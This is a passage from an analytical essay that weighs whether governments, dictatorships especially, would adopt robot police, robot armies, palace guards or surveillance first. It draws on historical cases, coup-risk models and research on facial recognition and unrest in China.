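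Even the cases in the table have police forerunners. Grunge's *The Untold Truth Of Tear Gas* cites Feigenbaum's comment to Vox that French police may have experimented with a precursor of tear gas shortly before the First World War. The Canadian company Pedsco was making X-ray equipment when its local police asked for a machine to handle suspect packages. It now sells robots to police and armies worldwide, according to its own entry in The Robot Report's *Pedsco (Canada) Ltd*.

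Some machines are built for both military and domestic use from the start, so there is no lag to measure. According to Gizmodo's *CUTLASS Supreme*, Northrop Grumman developed Cutlass, a bomb-disposal robot it first demonstrated in 2007, for both military and domestic security forces. A humanoid robot sold to anyone who can pay would be a similar case.

Governments bring home military methods as well as machines. In *Policing Empires* (2023), the sociologist Julian Go traces how Britain and the United States brought colonial methods of control to their own cities. Robert Peel set up a police force in Ireland in 1814 and London's Metropolitan Police in 1829. August Vollmer fought in the Philippines in 1898 and took charge of policing in Berkeley, California, in 1905, where he drew on his army experience. Go argues that officials borrowed such methods when they saw a minority at home as a threat,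 much as they had seen colonised people abroad. If he is right, how soon a military device is used at home depends at least as much on whom the government fears as on when the device becomes available.

### Why these cases don't give an average

The five lags in the table average about ten years, but the table includes only equipment that reached the police. Adding ten years to a forecast for robot armies could therefore give too early a date for robot police. Suppose, for illustration, that ten kinds of equipment entered army service 20 years ago, and four of them reached the police after 5, 8, 12 and 15 years. The average lag for those four is 10 years. The other six will each have taken more than 20 years if they ever reach the police, so the average for all ten would be above 16. If some of them never do, there is no average for all ten to calculate.

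Robots with less-lethal weapons could be one of the missing cases. *Robotics for Law Enforcement* (Nguyen and Bott, 2000), a US Navy report for the Justice Department, described military prototypes that carried launchers for such weapons. Twenty-six years later, no police force is known to use ground robots like these routinely on crowds. The report's 65 survey respondents, nearly half of them from tactical units, mainly wanted robots that could deliver small items, let officers talk to someone from a distance, and carry out surveillance.

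The dates are also too uncertain to average. The lag for Haiti is 24 years if counted from a Predator but 3 if counted from a Ukrainian quadcopter. The cases aren't independent either, since a single war can release several kinds of equipment at once. At best, the cases make it plausible that a military robot could reach some police force within a few years and that most forces might wait decades.

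### When the army itself comes

The British Army used its first bomb-disposal robots inside the United Kingdom because the bombs it had to deal with were there. A government that deploys soldiers at home can use military machines there without waiting for the police to acquire them.

The Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989, after weeks of protests centred on Tiananmen Square. Residents surrounded the army's trucks, and the troops pulled back. On the night of 3 June the army returned with tanks and live ammunition and shot its way into the city centre. By morning it controlled the square. Hundreds of people died, and some estimates are much higher.

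The government then had to find the organisers, which tanks could not do. The police published a list of 21 wanted student leaders, while universities and workplaces questioned people about their actions during the protests. Several of the 21 escaped abroad. Martial law ended in January 1990. The government strengthened the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force for internal security, to prepare it better for future protests.

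Northern Ireland shows what happens when soldiers stay. In July 1970 about 3,000 British troops sealed off part of Belfast's Falls Road area and kept people indoors for a day and a half while they searched houses. They found weapons, but four people died and many residents turned against the army. In August 1971 soldiers arrested more than 300 suspected militants. Their lists of suspects were so out of date that the authorities released about a hundred people within two days.

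The army could enforce a curfew and raid houses, but it relied on others to identify which houses to raid. From the mid-1970s the British government gave the police the lead again. Soldiers kept patrolling until 2007, which shows that an army can patrol for years, but they did so in support of a police force that gathered evidence and took people to court.

Soldiers can also bring the habits of war to police work. During the Los Angeles riots of 1992, police officers and marines answered a call about a domestic dispute at a house in nearby Compton. Someone inside fired a shotgun, and an officer shouted to the marines to cover him. Police officers use this to mean aiming at the house and being ready to fire, but marines use it to mean firing so that the other man can move. The marines fired about 200 rounds into the house, which had children in it, and luckily hit nobody.

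### Could one drone force do both jobs?

Amodei's claim that a single drone swarm could defeat any army and suppress dissent at home is convincing for the night of 3 June 1989, when Chinese troops fired on protesters in Beijing, but much less convincing for the months that followed.

Suppose a government has 100,000 armed drones, built for a war with its neighbour, and 300,000 people fill the main square of its capital. The government wants everyone out, so the drones don't have to tell violent people from peaceful ones. The capability and stock dates have already passed, and a single order would meet the permission and adoption dates too, if whoever controls the drones obeys it. The drones could be over the square within an hour. The crowd couldn't plead with them, or surround them as Beijing's residents surrounded the trucks.

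The next morning, a shopkeeper reports a burglary, two drivers are fighting over a collision, and a witness knows who printed the leaflets but is afraid to talk. The swarm can film all of them, but it can't interview the witness, search the printer's flat or pull the drivers apart. If the police have stopped coming to work, the government can hardly run the city, even though it controls the empty square.

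A government with only a drone army would also have trouble with a strike, because it could chase strikers off the railway but couldn't run the trains. Forethought expects that advanced AI could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, because machines could take over the strikers' jobs. That would require robots that can drive trains and stock shops, as well as software for office work.

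"One force" might instead mean a mixed fleet with shared factories, software and commanders, in which some machines fight and others make arrests. This is more plausible, and it would make the move from war to policing easier than it was for the marines in Compton, because software can hold the rules for both and switch between them without carrying over old habits. But someone still has to write and test the police rules, and a commander who can switch a machine to those rules can also switch it back. The machines that make arrests would also still need working hands. In 2000, Nguyen and Bott concluded that no single robot could do everything the police wanted beyond bomb disposal, and recommended two sizes of robot with exchangeable tools.

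A robot army could therefore make violent repression possible almost at once and leave daily policing to people for years.

### Would a government still need daily policing?

A defender of the one-force claim can reply that the police do much of their daily work because they don't know who did what. If cameras and drones follow everyone, and everyone knows an armed machine is nearby, most people may stop breaking the rules. The government would then have fewer crimes to investigate and fewer people to arrest.

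Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Even if people just multiplied the two, a $900 fine with a 10 per cent chance of being caught would deter them only as much as a $100 fine with a 90 per cent chance. Good surveillance would let a government rule with milder penalties, which are easier to impose without officers.

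The government might not have to fetch offenders either. Without using any robots, it could send a message telling them to report to a police station by six o'clock, and freeze their bank accounts if they didn't. Chinese courts already stop people who ignore certain judgments from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets.

Suppose a city makes 100 arrests a day. If surveillance and fear prevent 60 of the offences, and 30 of the remaining 40 offenders come in when the government tells them to, officers have to fetch only ten people, and a much smaller force could do the work. These numbers are invented, but a drop that large would matter a great deal to a ruler who worries that the police may not obey him.

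The threat to freeze people's accounts works best on those who have something to lose and are calm enough to think about it, and much less well on someone who is drunk, in a rage or having a psychotic episode. It also depends on most people giving in separately. If 50,000 people ignore their messages on the same day, the government has to carry out its threat against all of them or admit it was bluffing, and freezing that many accounts could damage the economy it depends on. An armed drone can add only a threat to kill. That threat is hard to believe as a response to shoplifting, and people who do believe it may decide they have nothing left to lose.

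A government that relied on surveillance and fear would still have to send people after the ten offenders who didn't come in, and those ten would tend to be the most likely to fight.

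## Would a government want robotic police before a robotic army?

Police officers can refuse to go after the most violent offenders or to clear protesters from a square. A ruler who fears his own population therefore has a reason to automate the police first, while one who fears a neighbouring country has a reason to start with the army. These motives mainly affect when a government adopts the robots.

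### When the police aren't enough

Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who ruled Tunisia until January 2011, kept order with police and internal security agencies. He kept the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. When protests overwhelmed the police, he ordered the army to help, but its chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, refused, and Ben Ali fled abroad.

Svolik (2012) argues in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that police handle everyday repression in most dictatorships but don't have the people, equipment or training to stop an uprising of several tens of thousands. The ruler then needs soldiers, who demand concessions in return. The weapons and privileges that let soldiers put down the opposition also let them threaten the ruler.

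In Egypt and Syria the armed forces ran their own businesses, which Svolik compares to the payments Roman emperors made to their guards. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that would have expanded the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress did because it feared a coup.

Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can bring down a ruler by standing aside during an uprising as well as by staging a coup, and that a competent army often survives the change of government, so it may have little reason to fight for the old one. Robots have no careers to protect under the next president, so a robot riot force might have spared Tunisia's Ben Ali the choice between a weak army that wouldn't save him and a strong one that might remove him.

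### How much does defection matter?

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. It found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, but only 26 per cent of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that this is partly because soldiers and police are more willing to defect when a government's opponents aren't trying to kill them.

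*Why Civil Resistance Works*, E-International Relations' review of the pair's later book, reports that defections by security forces raise a campaign's probability of success by 60 per cent. A 30 per cent chance of success would become 48 per cent if that increase is relative, or 90 per cent if it is in percentage points.

Either figure would alarm a dictator, but neither proves that defections cause governments to fall, because soldiers may change sides when they can see that the movement is about to win. The figures also leave out campaigns that never began because the police arrested the organisers before anyone marched. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, criticises many studies of repression for looking only at cases where the security forces have already failed to detect or deter opposition.

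Researchers also define "success" narrowly, usually counting a campaign as successful if the government falls, or a territory gains independence, within a year of the campaign's peak. In Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), Chenoweth herself warns that defections don't always bring real change. In Egypt in 2011, the generals let President Hosni Mubarak fall and then governed the country themselves.

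Nonviolent movements have also become less successful. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) puts their success rate since 2010 at under 34 per cent, down from as much as 65 per cent in the 1990s. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which uses a different measure, says about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements, whose average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Another possible reason, listed by Peace Science Digest, is that governments have become better at keeping their security forces from defecting. If so, rulers need robots less than they did thirty years ago, because their human enforcers are more reliable.

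### Most dictators fall to insiders

According to research cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015), coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. In Milan Svolik's data on such changes, popular uprisings account for about 11 per cent and foreign intervention for about 5 per cent. Almost half of all changes of leader in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008, including lawful ones, involved the military (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016).

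On these figures, a dictator should fear his generals most, then crowds, then foreign armies. But foreign armies may have removed so few dictators because most countries had armies to deter invasion. Coups and uprisings also overlap, as in Egypt, where the generals might have kept Mubarak if the crowds had gone home.

A ruler who took the figures seriously might want a robot palace guard before robot police or a robot army. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état* summarises research by Erica De Bruin, who finds that coups are less likely to succeed when the ruler has presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside the army's command. A few thousand armed machines around the palace, the parliament and the television station might be enough. They wouldn't need to be able to handcuff people, and a small country could buy them long before it could equip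 a national police force with robots.

### Why an enemy can keep generals loyal

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and they usually conclude that a ruler is in most danger from his army when he needs it most. McMahon and Slantchev disagree. They argue that a general who seizes power must then face the ruler's enemy himself, so a serious threat gives him a reason to stay loyal, as long as the ruler knows how serious it is.

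In their model, a general gets a benefit b, between 0 and 1, if he stays loyal and the army then defeats the enemy. He gets 1 if he takes power and then defeats the enemy, and nothing if he loses at either stage. Attempting a coup costs him c. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds and q the chance that his army beats the enemy, he stays loyal when

bq ≥ pq − c, which is the same as (p − b)q ≤ c.

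The two chances depend on the army's strength s, which combines its resources with the general's competence. If the ruler's own defences have strength 1 and the enemy has strength T, then p = s / (s + 1) and q = s / (s + T).

Suppose s is 3, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1. The coup has a 75 per cent chance of success. Against a weak enemy with a strength of 1, the general also has a 75 per cent chance of winning the war, so (p − b)q is 0.26. This is more than c, so he rebels. Against an enemy with a strength of 12, his chance of winning the war falls to 20 per cent and (p − b)q falls to 0.07. This is less than c, so he stays loyal.

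The danger comes when the ruler misjudges the enemy and builds up the army against a threat that only the generals know is small. The generals then have both the means and a reason to rebel. McMahon and Slantchev also cite two studies that found coups less likely when a country is at war or even in a crisis.

The model's "enemy" can be foreign or domestic, but the argument has different consequences for robot armies and robot police. A ruler at war can trust his generals more than usual, so he would buy military robots mainly because they fight well. A ruler at peace may want robots because he distrusts his officers, but replacing them is risky.

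Suppose a general facing the weak enemy has a comfortable position, with b at 0.65. He stays loyal, since (p − b)q is only 0.075. If he then learns that robots will take over his army and expects his benefit to fall to 0.4, he has a reason to rebel before they arrive. Announcing a robot army could therefore provoke a coup, even if the ruler wants the robots to prevent one. Police officers would also resent being replaced, but they are usually less able to seize power, so a nervous ruler may find it safer to replace them first.

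### One security force or several?

Fear of coups also affects how rulers organise their enforcers. Greitens argues that a dictator who fears a coup sets up several competing agencies and recruits from groups he trusts. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had four such military forces, including the Republican Guard, and several intelligence agencies, and no authority coordinated them. A dictator who mainly fears unrest does better with one agency that recruits from the whole of society, because it learns more about the population. A dictator therefore can't fully protect himself against both coups and unrest.

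In her account, the choice affects how many people the government kills. Competing agencies with poor information can't easily pick out the organisers, and their agents have reasons to escalate. A single well-informed agency can rely more on surveillance and early arrests.

Robots would solve part of this problem, because a ruler could have a large police force without recruiting from groups he distrusts. But robots wouldn't have relatives and friends in every district to tell them who was angry. The ruler would also have to choose between putting all the robots under one commander, who could remove him, and dividing them among rival commanders, who might again work badly together.

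### Watching people instead of fighting them

Surveillance lets a government act before it needs force, but it used to take an enormous staff. By Greitens's count, East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, and the Soviet Union had one internal security employee for every 5,830. In the invented country of 100 million people, the East German ratio would require about 600,000 officers and the Soviet ratio about 17,000. If software let the smaller agency watch as many people as the larger one, a ruler would need over half a million fewer employees, any of whom might be disloyal.

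In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese authorities buy facial-recognition software in response to unrest and whether it works. They compared contracts for the software, drawn from almost 3 million government purchases, with 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. The incidents included protests, public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott.

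Security agencies bought more after unrest rose in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its normal variation), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, which suggests that officials were reacting to the unrest.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore looked at unrest predicted from the local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Thunder can keep people off the streets, but it has no obvious connection with a police department's software budget. The effect on purchases was larger when measured this way, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

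The software's effect on unrest was harder to measure. Troubled places buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually goes with more unrest. The weather's effect was about a quarter smaller in prefectures with one standard deviation more facial recognition, so weather that would otherwise have brought eight extra incidents would bring about six. Combining the software with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

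Facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result is less likely to merely reflect modern, well-run local government. But the purchases, unlike the weather, weren't random, and a prefecture that bought the software may also have recruited more informants. The main estimate is also fairly uncertain, and is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only when the researchers adjust for differences in population. They don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

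A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs. This is some of the best available evidence of machines reducing a government's need for human enforcers, and no robots were involved. The evidence covers only new recruits, so it doesn't show that the total number of police fell.

Good surveillance weakens the case for riot robots because it leads to fewer riots. But it could also make a government more fragile. If the government hires fewer patrol officers for ten years and then misses the start of a large uprising, it will need the army sooner than Ben Ali did. A cautious ruler might want to keep some crowd-control machines in reserve in case that happens.

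### Why the army might still come first

A government usually has more urgent reason to build robots against a foreign rival than against a restless population. If one country builds robot soldiers, as in the arms race in *AI 2027*, its neighbour may lose a war by waiting to do the same, while a government that keeps its human police for another five years may lose nothing.

War also kills soldiers much faster than police work kills officers, which is why Ukraine's army uses robots to deliver supplies. An army loses a trained soldier with each death, and enough deaths can turn the public against a war. Police bought robots early for bomb disposal, which is similarly dangerous, but few officers regularly handle bombs.

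Robots would also be easier to fund for an army than for the police. A defence ministry can order machines for a whole country, while California alone has more than 500 police and sheriff's departments, each with its own budget. Local buyers can still move fast, as Chinese prefectures did when they bought their own facial recognition, but a patrol robot costs more than a software licence. In a war, the army would also have first claim on both money and machines.

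Human police are also cheap in many countries. If one robot working around the clock replaces about three officers, as estimated earlier, it saves money only if its yearly cost, including repairs and supervision, is less than that of three officers. That limit is $30,000 where an officer costs $10,000 a year, and $240,000 where an officer costs $80,000. Police robots should therefore pay for themselves first in rich countries, many of which are democracies that would hesitate to arm them. A dictator in a poor country would have to want them for their obedience rather than to save money. He might accept the extra expense, since he already gives out privileges and business deals in exchange for loyalty.

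Many rulers also have human enforcers who are loyal enough. Meng and Paine find in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that governments founded by rebels typically last a long time, because the leaders share power with commanders who fought beside them. Other rulers rely on foreign troops. In 2011, 1,200 Saudi troops helped save Bahrain's monarchy.

Soldiers' loyalty may not last, though. In Syria, the Assad family favoured officers from its own Alawi minority, and in 2012 Svolik thought they had reason to "fight tooth and nail" for the government, since they might fall with it. The army fought for more than a decade and then collapsed within two weeks in late 2024. A ruler can't easily tell how loyal his soldiers are until he needs them, and robots ordered at that point would arrive too late.

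### Who guards the robots?

Robots would move the guardianship dilemma to the people who command, program and repair them. Svolik quotes the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a tyrant could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". With a robot force, a ruler would depend on the opinion of far fewer guards, but would depend more on each one.

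Suppose that each of 300,000 police officers has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to attack a crowd, and that they decide independently. About 30,000 refuse, and the ruler can use the rest. If one person holds the codes for an equally strong robot force and is just as likely to refuse, the ruler has a 10 per cent chance of losing the whole force when it is needed. The average loss is the same, but with the robots the ruler loses either everything or nothing. Human forces can also hold or fail as a whole, because soldiers watch what their comrades do, as the Syrian collapse showed.

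The ruler could give the codes to his son, but sons have overthrown fathers before. He could also divide them among five people and require all five to agree. Nobody could then stage a coup alone, but if each had a 10 per cent chance of refusing, there would be a 41 per cent chance that the robots would not be activated. If any one of the five could activate the robots, someone would almost certainly do so when the ruler needed them, but any of the five could also use them to overthrow him.

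Automating surveillance also creates guardians. In *Preventive Repression* (2018), Dragu and Przeworski describe how agents who stop opposition before it can organise may use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense. For example, the people who run a facial-recognition system can see whom ministers meet. A country that imports its robots may also depend on a foreign company, and therefore on that company's government, for repairs and updates.

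### Short-staffed democracies

An elected government that will leave office if it loses an election doesn't need a force to keep it in power. Its police chiefs want machines mostly because they can't fill vacancies, which is a poor reason to buy armed ones.

A round-the-clock position takes four to five officers to staff, so a town with 30 vacancies among its 300 police jobs would have six or seven such positions empty. Robots could fill any that involve watching a station entrance or directing traffic. A machine that could only fire tear gas would fill none of them and would sit unused for most of the year. Officers seldom use force, so automating it would save very little of their time.

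Police in democracies sometimes have a reason to want armed robots, but a department needs only one or two for emergencies like the 2016 Dallas shooting. The same country's army may face a rival with thousands of armed robots. A democracy can therefore end up with an armed robot army and unarmed police robots without deciding that either should come first.

This changes if an elected leader decides to stay in power illegally. He would then have a dictator's reasons for wanting obedient machines, but perhaps only months to get them, so he would probably try to use the army's robots.

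### Which fear matters most?

*Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) finds that armies are most likely to intervene in politics when the threat of mass opposition is moderate, so a ruler's desire for robot police doesn't simply grow with that threat. When the threat is small, the ruler can keep soldiers out of repression. When it is very large, he has to give them whatever they ask for, so they have no need to overthrow him. In between, the two sides bargain, and each tests how far the other will go.

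Robot police would be most useful to a ruler facing a moderate threat, who needs help against crowds but can still say no to his generals. If the threat were very large, he would want them even more, but the generals would be very unlikely to let him buy their replacements and might buy the robots themselves.

| Situation | Strongest motive | Probable first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship or democracy with a powerful, hostile neighbour | Avoiding defeat | Military robots |
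| Dictatorship with safe borders and moderate unrest | Depending less on soldiers | Surveillance, then machines that disperse crowds |
| Dictatorship whose ruler mainly fears a coup | Surviving the first night | A small armed guard |
| Dictatorship with cheap, loyal police | Saving money | Surveillance software and human officers |
| Rich democracy at peace, short of police | Filling vacancies | Unarmed patrol and traffic robots |

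A dictator who faces both a hostile neighbour and an angry population would probably still buy military robots first. He could lose the country in a war, and he could use the same robots against an uprising in the capital. He would want separate police robots mainly if he didn't trust the generals who controlled the military ones.
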